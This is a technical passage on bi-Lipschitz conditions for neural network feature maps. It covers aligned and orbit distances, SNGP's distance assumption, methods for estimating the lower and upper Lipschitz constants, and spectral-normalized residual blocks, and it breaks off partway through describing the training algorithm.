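Let a meaningless change have size a and a meaningful one size b. The upper bound allows the first to move the features by as much as L2·a, and the lower bound forces the second to move them by at least L1·b. The meaningful change is certain to move the features further only if L1·b is greater than L2·a, that is, if

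b/a > L2/L1

The right-hand side is the distortion, which is never below 1. If the distortion is 6, the meaningful change has to be more than six times as large as the meaningless one. Even when a map preserves every distance exactly, the guarantee requires b to be larger than a.

Low distortion is harmful when the meaningless change is larger than the meaningful one. By the same argument with the two changes swapped, the meaningless change must move the features further whenever a/b exceeds L2/L1.

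The pixel distance between two images can be larger for a harmless change than for one that alters the meaning. If every pixel is either 0 or 1, the straight-line distance between two images is the square root of the number of pixels in which they differ. Shifting a vertical line, ten pixels long and one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns ten pixels off and ten on, so the distance is √20 ≈ 4.5. Opening a three-pixel gap in the right side of an O turns it into a C but changes only three pixels, so the distance is √3 ≈ 1.7. The first distance is about 2.6 times the second, so every feature map with a distortion below that ratio must also place the two lines farther apart than the O and the C. Shifting the line by five pixels also changes 20 pixels, so it gives the same distance as shifting it by one.

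According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), straight-line distance is often a good choice for tables of measurements, with an exception for image-like data. The distortion still depends on the units. A map that returns a height in metres and a weight in kilograms unchanged has distortion 1. If we enter the height in millimetres but leave the features in metres and kilograms, the distortion becomes 1,000.

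### Guarantees that reach past a change of class

The upper bound gives a radius around each input within which a readout cannot change its answer. This guarantee is desirable only if the correct answer also stays the same within that radius.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Pixel distance is not aligned for photographs. In one of their examples, a change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

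They argue that no choice of radius rules out errors where the distance is misaligned. Let ε* be the distance from an input x to the nearest input of a different class. If the distance is misaligned at x, some input of x's own class lies further away than ε*. A classifier whose answer is constant around x up to a radius of ε* or less may misclassify that input. If the radius exceeds ε*, the classifier is certain to misclassify the nearest input of the different class.

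Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits with brightness between 0 and 1. They measured distance mainly by the largest change in any pixel. One model provably classifies at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel.

For each of 100 test images, the researchers searched the training set for a similar-looking image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved the test image towards this match as far as the limit of 0.4 allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people labelled the altered images. At least 70% of these people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the handmade ones.

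The certified model still gave the original digit for 96% of the automatic images, but it matched the human labels on only 63%. On the handmade images it matched the human labels on 12%, about chance for ten digits. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label stays correct throughout the radius.

These images are deliberate worst cases, so 12% does not estimate everyday accuracy, and the comparison with other models is more informative. On the automatically generated images that people had given a new label, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, and five networks with defences against small changes agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Networks trained to withstand larger changes also did worse.

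According to Tramèr and colleagues, such a model can do well on the test set because it uses features that predict the label in the dataset but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but people don't recognize an 8 that way.

The result concerns the final classification, and Tramèr and colleagues say that it implies nothing about the feature layers. This is consistent with the inequality. If L1 is positive, a 3 and the altered image that people read as a 5 have different features, but the readout can still give both the same answer, so a lower bound on feature distance does not prevent this error.

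An aligned distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, we could classify every input correctly by keeping one labelled example per class and assigning each input to the class of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 for two inputs of the same class and 1 otherwise.

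This last distance also shows that alignment with labels is not enough. A map that sends all inputs of a class to one point, with the points for different classes equally far apart, satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition for this distance with a distortion of 1. But it gives all inputs of a class the same features, however different they look. To prevent this feature collapse, d must also reflect differences between inputs of the same class.

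### Distances between orbits

The proof rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance, but a distance can still handle one known kind of meaningless change correctly. Suppose we know that shifting an image never matters, where pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. All shifted versions of an image form its orbit. The distance between two orbits is the smallest distance between any version of one image and any version of the other.

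The orbit distance between the line and its shifted copy is 0. Between the O and the C it is still √3, because every shifted C has three fewer dark pixels than the O and so differs from it in at least three pixels. A map that is bi-Lipschitz for the orbit distance therefore gives the two lines identical features and the two letters different ones.

Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023), in *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory*, study which orbit distances such maps can preserve. They consider groups of transformations that preserve straight-line distance. We can combine and undo the transformations in a group without leaving it. Their examples include shifting a signal in time, relabelling the nodes of a graph and reordering the points of a point cloud. The features should lie in Euclidean space, where standard search and clustering tools work.

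The simplest group consists of doing nothing and flipping the sign. The orbit of x is then {x, −x}, and the distance between the orbits of x and y is the smaller of ‖x − y‖ and ‖x + y‖. For single numbers, the absolute value |x| preserves this distance exactly. For example, 3 and −2 are 5 apart as numbers, but their orbits are 1 apart, and so are |3| and |−2|. The map |x| therefore has L1 = L2 = 1 when d is the orbit distance, but L1 = 0 when d is the ordinary distance, because it maps 1 and −1 to the same number.

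With two or more coordinates, taking the absolute value of each one fails because it merges distinct orbits, such as those of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 2 apart. The table of all products xᵢxⱼ is unchanged when all signs flip, and it does distinguish the orbits. But an input of length c has features of length c², so the ratio of feature distance to input distance from the origin is c. This ratio approaches 0 near the origin, which forces L1 = 0, and grows without bound far from it, so no finite L2 exists. Dividing the table by ‖x‖ gives a positive L1 and a finite L2.

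For two inputs of length 1, let t be the absolute value of their inner product. The squared distance between the orbits is 2 − 2t, and the squared distance between the features is 2 − 2t². The ratio of the distances is therefore

√((1 − t²)/(1 − t)) = √(1 + t)

which lies between 1 and √2. Cahill and colleagues prove that the same constants hold for inputs of all lengths, and that no map into Euclidean space achieves a distortion below √2 for this group.

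When the order of a list of numbers doesn't matter, sorting preserves the orbit distance exactly. The lists (3, 1) and (1, 2) are √5 apart as written. Sorting turns them into (1, 3) and (1, 2), which are 1 apart, and this is their orbit distance. Balan and coauthors developed bi-Lipschitz maps based on sorting for the harder case in which each item is itself a list of numbers.

These maps cannot be differentiable everywhere. If a function of one number satisfies f(x) = f(−x) and has a derivative at 0, that derivative must be 0. Close to 0, the features then move far less than the input, so L1 = 0. The absolute value has a positive L1 only because it has a kink at 0. Cahill and colleagues prove that, for finite groups, an invariant map with a positive L1 is not differentiable at any point left in place by a transformation other than the identity. The origin is always such a point. This excludes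 networks built only from smooth operations and all polynomials, including the bispectrum, a popular description of signals that is unchanged by time shifts.

Computation can be another obstacle. Max filtering, which Cahill and colleagues describe, compares the input with a set of templates. Each feature is the largest inner product between one template and any version of the input. With enough templates, this gives a bi-Lipschitz map for every finite group, and Balan and coauthors later generalized the method to a family called coorbit embeddings. Trying every version takes little computation for the 784 shifts of a digit image, but a graph with ten nodes has 3,628,800 relabellings. According to *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (2026), the best possible distortion for such maps is known exactly only in certain special cases.

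Orbit distances also discount only the transformations in the group. Thickening the ten-pixel line by one column changes ten pixels, which gives a distance of about 3.2. No shift reduces this distance, so it is still larger than the distance between O and C. But a group can be too large. If it contains all rotations, a 6 and a 9 may be in the same orbit, and then any map that satisfies the bound for the orbit distance gives them the same output.

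### Distances along the data

We can also measure the distance between two inputs along the shortest path that stays among realistic inputs, rather than along a straight line that may pass through unrealistic ones. This treats the realistic inputs as a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all inputs. On three quarters of a circle, for example, the two ends are much closer in a straight line than along the curve.

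Measuring distance along paths through the data helps when two inputs look close but no realistic sequence connects them directly. It doesn't help with the shifted line, because a path's length in pixel distance is never shorter than the straight-line distance between its endpoints, so the shift still has a size of at least √20. The distance between the O and the C may grow, but only if images with a half-faded gap are unrealistic. If such images belong to the data, gradually fading the three pixels is a permitted path, and the distance stays at √3.

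The manifold is also unknown. A common way to estimate distance along it is to link each example to its nearest neighbours and add up the lengths of the links on the shortest path between two examples. A single false link between separate regions can make many of these estimates too short. An input unlike the training data may lie off the estimated manifold, where this distance is undefined, which is a serious drawback for methods meant to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

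### Semantic distances and the assumption behind SNGP

A single edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase may change almost every word and preserve the meaning. Liu and colleagues therefore state the bi-Lipschitz condition for SNGP using a "suitable" metric on the data.

Stating the condition this way doesn't specify where the metric comes from. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, also wants a distance that captures semantic rather than pixel-wise differences, and considers it hard to define. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) makes a similar point about high-dimensional data in general. We could take the distance from another network, such as a sentence encoder, which turns sentences into vectors that are close when the meanings are similar. But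 if the encoder gives two different sentences the same vector, their distance is 0, and the upper bound forces the new network to give them the same vector too, so the encoder's feature collapse carries over to the new network.

SNGP's spectral normalization limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance, both measured as Euclidean distances. No step of training computes or depends on a semantic distance. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) points out, for a related method, that the constraint on the network has to use the same distance as the guarantee derived from it.

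The first paper on SNGP, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), claims that the condition usually leads a network to preserve a semantically meaningful distance rather than pixel distance. It argues that the upper bound keeps the network from being too sensitive to meaningless changes in the input, while the lower bound keeps it from ignoring meaningful ones. This works only if the input distance d is already larger for meaningful changes than for meaningless ones.

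Liu and colleagues raise the objection themselves in the later version. They reply that a bound for the surface distance still implies a bound for the semantic one, with looser constants. If the semantic distance between two inputs is ρ times their surface distance, then

(L1/ρ) · semantic distance ≤ feature distance ≤ (L2/ρ) · semantic distance

This is correct for any single pair with a positive ρ. But ρ varies from pair to pair, so constants that hold for all pairs must allow for its largest and smallest values. The guaranteed distortion is then L2/L1 multiplied by the ratio of the largest ρ to the smallest.

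Suppose the shift of the line has a semantic size of 0.1 and the change from O to C has a semantic size of 1. A map that preserves pixel distance moves the features by 4.5 for the shift and by 1.7 for the change of letter. Relative to semantic distance, its upper constant is at least 4.5/0.1 = 45 and its lower constant is at most 1.7/1 = 1.7, so its distortion is at least 26. The change of letter is only ten times as large as the shift in semantic distance, so the condition b/a > L2/L1 fails, as it did in pixel distance. Converting the constants to semantic distance changes both sides of the condition, but the shift still moves the features further than the change of letter does.

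If the shift has a semantic size of 0, no finite upper constant exists for semantic distance, because a positive L1 in pixel distance forces the two lines to have different features. A designer who wants features that do not change at all under shifts must therefore give up the lower bound in pixel distance.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that spectral normalization applies the same limits in every direction, whether or not a change in that direction is meaningful. They contrast it with data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples, such as rotated images, so that it learns to ignore the alteration. This method uses knowledge about which changes are meaningful without requiring a formula for d. However, people who understand the data must supply that knowledge, and the benefit is most reliable for inputs close to the altered examples. Liu and colleagues recommend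 combining the two methods where good alterations are available, but note that high-quality alterations are hard to obtain for genomic sequences.

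## Estimating the two constants for a trained network

We cannot check the ratio of feature distance to input distance for every pair of inputs, and computing L2 exactly is NP-hard, as Khromov and Singh recall in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023). Every known exact algorithm for such a problem can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. In practice we have to estimate the constants, and it matters whether the estimates are too high or too low.

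The smallest ratio in a sample of pairs is never below L1 and the largest is never above L2, so sampling overestimates L1 and underestimates L2. The network therefore appears to distort distances less than it does. A larger sample reduces the error but cannot reverse its direction. Methods that calculate guaranteed bounds from the weights instead underestimate L1 and overestimate L2.

| Method | Estimate of L1 | Estimate of L2 | Work |
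|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios of sampled pairs | too high | too low | one pass per input, one ratio per pair |
| Jacobian at sampled inputs | too high | too low | several passes per input |
| Search for collisions | too high | none | one gradient per step |
| Product of layer constants | too low, often 0 | too high | one calculation per layer |
| Semidefinite program | none | too high | one optimization over all hidden units |
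| Bound propagation | none | too high, for one region | one calculation per region |

### Ratios of sampled pairs

We sample ratios by running n inputs through the network and computing the ratio for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives about 12.5 million ratios for 5,000 inputs. Each input needs only one pass, so the method works for a network of any size. The middle of the histogram of these ratios describes typical stretching and settles quickly as n grows. But L1 and L2 depend on the histogram's two ends, which can be wrong even in a huge sample.

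A linear map on 100 dimensions with 99 singular values of 1 and one of 0 loses one direction, so L1 = 0. For a given pair of inputs, let u be the unit vector pointing from one to the other, and u₁ its component in the lost direction. The ratio for the pair is √(1 − u₁²). If we draw the inputs independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, u is equally likely to point in any direction, so u₁² averages 1/100 and the ratio is usually near √0.99 ≈ 0.995. A ratio below 0.5 requires u₁² above 0.75, which has probability under 10⁻³⁰. The smallest ratio among a million such pairs is typically around 0.88.

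The same happens at the upper end. If the exceptional singular value is 10 instead of 0, then L2 = 10, but the root-mean-square ratio is only 1.41.

Real inputs differ more in some directions than in others. If photographs never differ in a direction that the network discards, a high ratio of feature distance to input distance is correct for photographs. The estimate then fails for an unfamiliar input that does differ in that direction, and a detector has to handle such inputs.

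### Singular values of the Jacobian

The Jacobian J at one input covers all directions, including those that the sampled pairs miss. In the 100-dimensional example, the smallest singular value of J is 0, so computing it once gives the true L1.

Power iteration finds the largest singular value of J without writing out the whole matrix. We start with a random vector v of length 1, compute Jv and then Jᵀ(Jv), rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so v turns toward the most stretched direction. If the two largest singular values are 10 and 5, the second component shrinks fourfold relative to the first in every round. The estimate is the length of Jv, which never exceeds the largest singular value, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

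To estimate the smallest singular value, we can apply the same iteration to cI − JᵀJ, where I is the identity matrix and c is at least the square of the largest singular value. The least stretched direction now has the largest factor, but often by only a small margin. If the largest singular value is 10 and the two smallest are 0.1 and 0.2, then with c = 100 the factors are 99.99 and 99.96, and it takes about 7,700 rounds to shrink the second component tenfold relative to the first. Stopping early gives a value that is too high. For a network of moderate size, it is easier to compute the whole Jacobian and decompose it. If the network has fewer features than input numbers, the smallest stretching is 0 at every input.

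Khromov and Singh estimated L2 from below using the largest singular value of the Jacobian over many inputs. They measured the stretching of the network's final outputs, but the calculation is the same for features. On a fully connected ReLU network, they compared this estimate with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among pairs of training examples. At the end of training, the Jacobian estimate was 19.4 and the pairwise estimate was 8.8. The pairwise estimate was lower because the change in output between two inputs is the sum of the local changes along the segment joining them, so the ratio for a distant pair averages over steep and flat places.

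They also applied the method to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on 200,000 ImageNet images, and to a vision transformer on 50,000. Using all of ImageNet would require computing about 1.2 million Jacobians, each 1,000 by 150,528. According to Khromov and Singh, that takes almost as much computation as training the network once.

They argue that the estimate is nevertheless close to the true value near the data. In two dimensions, where they could cover the input space densely, they trained a classifier on three overlapping classes. The largest singular value was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 at a million points spread over the whole domain. The steepest places lay along the boundaries between classes, close to training points. For the smaller ResNet18, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest values and evaluated a million mixtures of them. The distribution of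 values shifted upwards by less than a factor of two.

The result is convincing in two dimensions. The mixtures are weaker evidence because they cover a tiny part of the space of images and nobody searched that space for the steepest point.

### Products of layer norms

The product of the layers' upper constants is the guaranteed upper bound on L2 that takes the least computation. For a linear or convolutional layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. A ReLU contributes a factor of 1, and a residual block x + g(x) contributes at most 1 plus the constant of g. The product is easy to compute for ResNet50.

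The result is guaranteed only if every factor is correct. For example, max pooling with overlapping windows can have a constant of 2, because one pixel may be the maximum of four windows. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) includes corrected constants for common activation functions.

In the two-dimensional example, the product was 389.1, about 2.7 times the value from dense sampling. For ResNet50, the product exceeded the largest singular value by about 40 orders of magnitude and was already around 10²⁷ before training, which makes it too large to be a useful upper bound.

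In random networks, the gap between the true L2 and the product of spectral norms widens quickly with depth. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) covers very wide networks with random weights and zero biases. With d inputs and k hidden layers, the true L2 is √(d·ln(e·k)) up to a constant factor. Going from one hidden layer to eleven multiplies this expression by 1.8. But each of the ten added weight matrices has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so the product grows by a factor of roughly 33,000.

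For these networks, the gradient at a single input is already within a factor of order √ln(e·k) of the true constant. This supports using local stretching as an estimate, but only at the start of training. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 256 units, Khromov and Singh found that training raised the lower estimate 63-fold and the product 66-fold.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, identify four reasons for the looseness of the product:

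- Units can be inactive for every input. The function ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) is always 0, so its L2 is 0, but the product is a million.
- Biases determine where each unit is steep. Two units can reach their steepest slopes in the same place and reinforce each other, or in different places. The product is the same in both cases.
- The scale of a ReLU unit is arbitrary. We can multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function, but the product can change. Every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product.
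- Uneven stretching in one layer can cancel uneven stretching in another. If a sequence of square matrices multiplies out to the identity, the product of their norms equals 1 only if each matrix stretches all directions equally.

The arbitrary scale is the easiest cause to remove. For a three-layer ReLU network with 100 units per layer, trained on handwritten digits, the plain product was 26.78. Kuang and colleagues reduced it to 21.94 by searching for the scales that minimize it, which took 31 seconds.

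They also argue that the bound need not be loose, because training that penalizes the product can find weights that bring it closer to the true constant. Their design replaces ReLU with pairs of cosines and sines. They compared it with four designs that have more elaborate certificates, training on handwritten digits with ten limits on L2 between 10 and 100. It reached the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method, so the advantage was in fitting the training data. The design does not protect against collapse, because each cosine-sine pair gives the same output for inputs a full period apart.

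### Semidefinite programs

A tighter upper bound uses the fact that when a ReLU's input rises, its output never falls and rises by at most the same amount. Spectral norms limit only the size of the change, not its direction.

The function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) has slope 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so L2 = 1. Multiplying the layer norms, √13 and √2, gives a bound of about 5.1. If we know only that each ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, the slope of the whole function lies between −2 and 3, which gives a bound of 3. No method that ignores biases can guarantee a smaller bound, because ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 10) has the same weights and a slope of 3 between x = 0 and x = 5.

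LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this reasoning to a whole network. For two inputs, let Δv be the difference in what enters a ReLU and Δφ the difference in what leaves it. Since the slope lies between 0 and 1,

Δφ · (Δφ − Δv) ≤ 0

LipSDP scales this inequality by a non-negative multiplier for each hidden unit and adds up the results. It finds the smallest γ for which the sum implies that the squared output distance is at most γ times the squared input distance. The guaranteed upper bound on L2 is √γ. For a given γ, the condition is that a matrix whose entries depend on the network's weights and the chosen multipliers has no negative eigenvalues. This makes the task a semidefinite program, a standard kind of convex optimization problem.

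The matrix has a row for every input and hidden unit, so the computation required rises steeply with width and depth. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP's bounds as the tightest available in polynomial time, but states that LipSDP has severe scaling problems on the deep and wide networks used in practice.

ECLipsE, a successor, splits the large problem into a sequence of small ones, so the computation grows only linearly with the number of layers. A faster version uses a formula at each layer but gives a somewhat looser bound. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), another successor, EP-LipSDP, turns the task into an eigenvalue problem without loosening the bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* still reports that the simple product can handle much larger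 networks than methods of this family.

On the digit network with 100 units per layer, ECLipsE took 4 minutes and 46 seconds to compute a bound of 17.88, compared with 26.78 from the plain product. Kuang and colleagues expect LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE. Adjusting the scales achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time, so it makes sense to try rescaling first for a network of this kind.

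### Bound propagation for local constants

Bound propagation starts with a region, such as all inputs within 0.1 of x, and computes, layer by layer, an interval containing every possible input to each unit. A ReLU whose interval is entirely negative has slope 0 throughout the region, and one whose interval is entirely positive has slope 1. Only the remaining units need the full range of slopes from 0 to 1.

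For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) and inputs between 1 and 2, both units have slope 1, so the bound is exactly 1. For inputs between −1 and 2, both units can switch, and the bound goes back to 3.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses such slope ranges to tighten the semidefinite bounds layer by layer. In small enough regions, its guaranteed bound came close to the largest singular value of the Jacobian at the centre, which is the lowest value the bound could have. According to Kuang and colleagues, bound propagation stops being informative in large regions.

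Some exact methods split the region into ever smaller pieces and others solve an integer program, but the running time of both can grow exponentially. To guarantee the decisions on 10,000 test images, we need 10,000 calculations, and the results don't cover pairs of images in different regions.

### Why a guaranteed L1 is harder

Sampling gives a lower bound on L2, and we can also compute a guaranteed upper bound. For L1, sampling gives an upper bound, but we usually have no lower bound.

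Local derivatives can't supply it, as the map around the circle shows. Ruling out collisions between distant inputs means examining pairs at every distance.

Multiplying the layers' lower constants rarely helps either, because the product is 0 if any layer maps two different inputs to the same output, even if those inputs never reach that layer.

The reasoning behind LipSDP also gives no useful lower bound for a plain ReLU network. It allows every ReLU any slope from 0 to 1, and if all slopes are 0, different inputs give the same output, so the only lower bound that follows is 0. Leaky ReLU, whose slope is never 0, and residual blocks, which add their unchanged input to the output of the learned part, avoid this particular problem.

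Disproving a large L1 is much easier, because it takes only one pair of distant inputs with nearly the same features. Random pairs seldom include such a collision, so we have to search for it.

### Searching for collisions

Suppose the Jacobian J(x) has a null space, a set of directions that it sends to zero. A step t in the null space has J(x)t = 0, so the features change only through the curvature of the map, by an amount proportional to the square of the step's length. We then compute the Jacobian at the new point, choose a step in its null space, and repeat.

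With n steps of length ε, the path has length nε, and the features move by at most an amount proportional to nε². If we fix the path length at C, this bound is proportional to Cε, so halving the step length and doubling the number of steps halves the bound.

The one-feature map h(x1, x2) = x1² + x2² shows this. At (1, 0), the null space of its Jacobian is the vertical direction. Each step of length ε at right angles to the line from the origin adds exactly ε² to the feature. Starting at (1, 0) and always moving anticlockwise, ten steps of 0.1 raise the feature from 1 to 1.1, while 100 steps of 0.01 raise it only to 1.01. Both walks end about 0.96 from the start, so the ratio of feature change to input distance falls from about 0.10 to 0.01.

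Smith, Huang and colleagues derive this walk in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), but require only that no step points against an earlier one. This guarantees only a distance of ε√n from the start, which shrinks to 0 as the steps get smaller over a fixed path length. The steps also have to point in roughly the same direction, as they do in the example.

The walk needs a full Jacobian and its singular vectors at every step, which is too expensive for large feature spaces. Smith and colleagues therefore use a cheaper search, their Algorithm 1. It starts from an image x₀, shifts it slightly, and repeats four operations:

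1. Draw a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the feature distance ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ with respect to x.
3. Remove from v its component along g, which leaves u = v − (v·g / g·g)·g.
4. Move x by a small multiple η of u.

The slight shift at the start is needed because the gradient is unusable at x₀, where the feature distance is 0. We can also restrict v to low frequencies, which change the broad light and dark areas of an image, or to high frequencies, which change its fine detail.

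Smith and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 images. In a standard residual network, it moved images away from their originals while changing the features little, whichever frequencies it used. They then added a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, after every residual block. In this network, the low-frequency search could no longer move an image without significantly changing its features, but the unrestricted and high-frequency searches still could. The filters reduced accuracy considerably.

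They also report distances for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Without spectral normalization, the unrestricted search moved images by 4.48 and features by 0.67, a ratio of 0.15. With the strictest normalization, the ratio was 0.20. Low-frequency searches gave ratios of 0.11 without normalization and 0.14 with the strictest. Each network's L1 is at most the smallest ratio found for it. Rescaling the features changes every ratio by the same factor, so whether 0.15 indicates collapse depends on how it compares with the ratios for ordinary pairs.

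The true L1 may be far lower, because Algorithm 1 is a weak search. It holds the feature distance constant only to first order, and each step adds η²‖Ju‖² to the squared distance. On the linear map with 100 dimensions, u is almost as random as v, so after many steps the ratio is again about 0.995, and the search misses a collision that the null-space walk finds in one step.

Taking a small extra step against g in each round would correct this by reducing the feature distance. On the linear map, these extra steps undo movement in the 99 preserved directions but not in the lost direction. The search for model metamers uses the same kind of descent but starts from noise instead of the original image.

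### A procedure and what its results establish

Someone with a trained network can combine these methods as follows.

1. Choose the layer, the set of inputs and the input distance, because both constants depend on all three.
2. Compute the ratios for all pairs among a few thousand inputs. Plot the histogram and look at the pairs with the lowest ratios.
3. Run power iteration at several hundred inputs until the values stop rising. Repeat it at mixtures of the inputs with the highest values. The largest result is the lower estimate of L2.
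4. Multiply the layer norms after adjusting the scales of the ReLU units. For a small network, also run ECLipsE. If only the surroundings of particular inputs matter, compute local bounds instead.
5. Search for collisions from many starting images, with the extra step against the gradient, and restrict the changes to kinds that matter for the task. Keep the lowest ratio.

Suppose the largest singular value is 20, the product of norms is a million, and the search finds two inputs that are 5 apart with features 0.1 apart. Then L2 lies between 20 and a million, L1 is at most 0.02, and the distortion is at least 20/0.02 = 1,000. These bounds are certain, apart from rounding errors, and they rule out low distortion.

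If the search had found no ratio below 0.5, that would not have shown that none exists, since a better search might have found one. A guaranteed radius for a readout has to use the upper bound of a million, not the lower estimate of 20, because the network may be steeper at an untested input.

The rule that inputs with features ε apart are at most ε/L1 apart requires a known lower bound on L1, and none of the five steps produces one. For most networks, this bound has to come from the design, for example from residual blocks whose learned part shrinks the distance between any two inputs.

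## Residual blocks with spectral normalization

A residual block computes F(x) = x + g(x), where the branch g is a short sequence of learned layers and the skip connection adds x to their output. If g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1, its output changes by less than its input does. The branch therefore cannot cancel the whole difference between two inputs, so the block has a positive lower constant.

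### The bounds for one block

The outputs for x and x' differ by (x − x') + (g(x) − g(x')). The second part is at most α‖x − x'‖ long. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths and at least the difference, so

(1 − α)‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(x')‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x'‖

If two inputs are 10 apart and α = 0.3, the branch contributes a difference of at most 3, so the outputs are between 7 and 13 apart.

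The proof covers every pair of inputs, however far apart, so it rules out collisions between distant points, which no test of the Jacobian can detect. It requires the input and output to have the same number of entries, because the block adds them, and d to be straight-line distance.

"Invertible Residual Networks" (Behrmann et al.) gives upper bounds of 1 + α on the Lipschitz constant of the block and 1/(1 − α) on that of its inverse. Since L1 is 1 divided by the Lipschitz constant of the inverse, the second bound gives the same lower constant, 1 − α. This constant cannot be improved without further assumptions, because the block x − αx multiplies every distance by exactly 1 − α.

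Smith and colleagues restate the result in an appendix with a lower constant of 1/(1 + α), which is wrong. For α = 0.5 this gives 0.67, but x − 0.5x halves every distance. Their proof of another theorem uses the correct constant, 1 − α. The error matters because 1/(1 + α) is positive for every α, even when the block can map all inputs to the same point. For α = 3 it gives a lower constant of 1/4, but the branch g(x) = −x has a constant of only 1, and x + g(x) is then 0 for every input.

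The same branch shows that α must be strictly below 1. The proposition Liu and colleagues use to justify SNGP allows α = 1, but its formula then gives L1 = 0. They do require constants below 1 in the text just before the proposition.

A small α is sufficient for a positive L1 but not necessary. The branch g(x) = 5x has α = 5, and its block multiplies every distance by 6. A block can shrink the distance between two inputs only if the change in the branch, g(x) − g(x'), has a component opposite to x − x'. If that component is never longer than β‖x − x'‖, for some β below 1, the block has a lower constant of at least 1 − β, whatever α is. Spectral normalization limits the size of the branch's change regardless of direction, so it also excludes many branches that would give a positive L1.

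### Ten blocks in sequence

The constants multiply across blocks, so a stack of n blocks has a lower bound of (1 − α)ⁿ and an upper bound of (1 + α)ⁿ.

| α in each of ten blocks | Guaranteed L1 | Guaranteed L2 | Largest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |

A lower Lipschitz constant of 10⁻¹⁰ is positive but too small to be useful. It allows two inputs whose features are 0.001 apart to be up to ten million apart. CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most about 55 apart, so the bound doesn't rule out any pair of them having features that close.

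A real network may distort distances far less than these bounds allow, but some networks attain them. The block that sends (x1, x2) to (1.9x1, 0.1x2) has α = 0.9, and ten such blocks in a row stretch one direction by a factor of 613 and shrink the other to 10⁻¹⁰ of its length.

Adding blocks barely changes the bounds if α is inversely proportional to the number of blocks. A hundred blocks with α = 0.01 have bounds of 0.37 and 2.7, almost the same as ten blocks with α = 0.1. In general, n blocks with α = a/n have bounds close to e⁻ᵃ and eᵃ when n is large. Behrmann and colleagues compare a residual network to Euler's method, which solves a differential equation in many small steps. In this comparison, increasing n with α = a/n corresponds to covering the same total time in more, smaller steps.

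### What the bounds cost in expressiveness

With ten blocks at α = 0.1, if one input change is more than 7.4 times as large as another, it must move the features further, even if only the smaller change is meaningful. For example, if a change of background has length 10 and a change of object has length 1, a method that looks for the nearest training example in feature space will match backgrounds before objects. A linear readout may still classify the photographs correctly because it can ignore whole directions in feature space.

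With α = 0.9, the network can shrink the background difference almost to zero, which may well help it classify inputs. The bounds also allow it to shrink any other difference, including one that would reveal an unfamiliar input.

A stack of blocks cannot compute some functions, whatever its depth and whatever the value of α below 1. For one-dimensional inputs, each block is strictly increasing, so no stack can compute −x or |x|. In the plane, the blocks deform space continuously without merging points, so a disc surrounded by a ring stays inside it, and no stack can move the two to opposite sides of a straight line.

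Extra coordinates remove this obstacle. Appending a zero to each point leaves all distances unchanged and lets the network lift the disc out of the plane. Behrmann and colleagues similarly add 13 channels of zeros to the three colour channels of images. Without the added channels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 2%. We would expect such a loss from the argument about the disc and the ring, but removing the channels also leaves the network with fewer weights, which could also explain the loss.

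### The algorithm

Limiting the spectral norm of every weight matrix in the branch is enough to keep α below 1, because common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh do not increase distances. If k layers each have a norm of at most c, α is at most cᵏ.

At each training step, the algorithm does the following for every weight matrix W:

1. Run one round of power iteration on W, starting from the vector v saved from the previous step.
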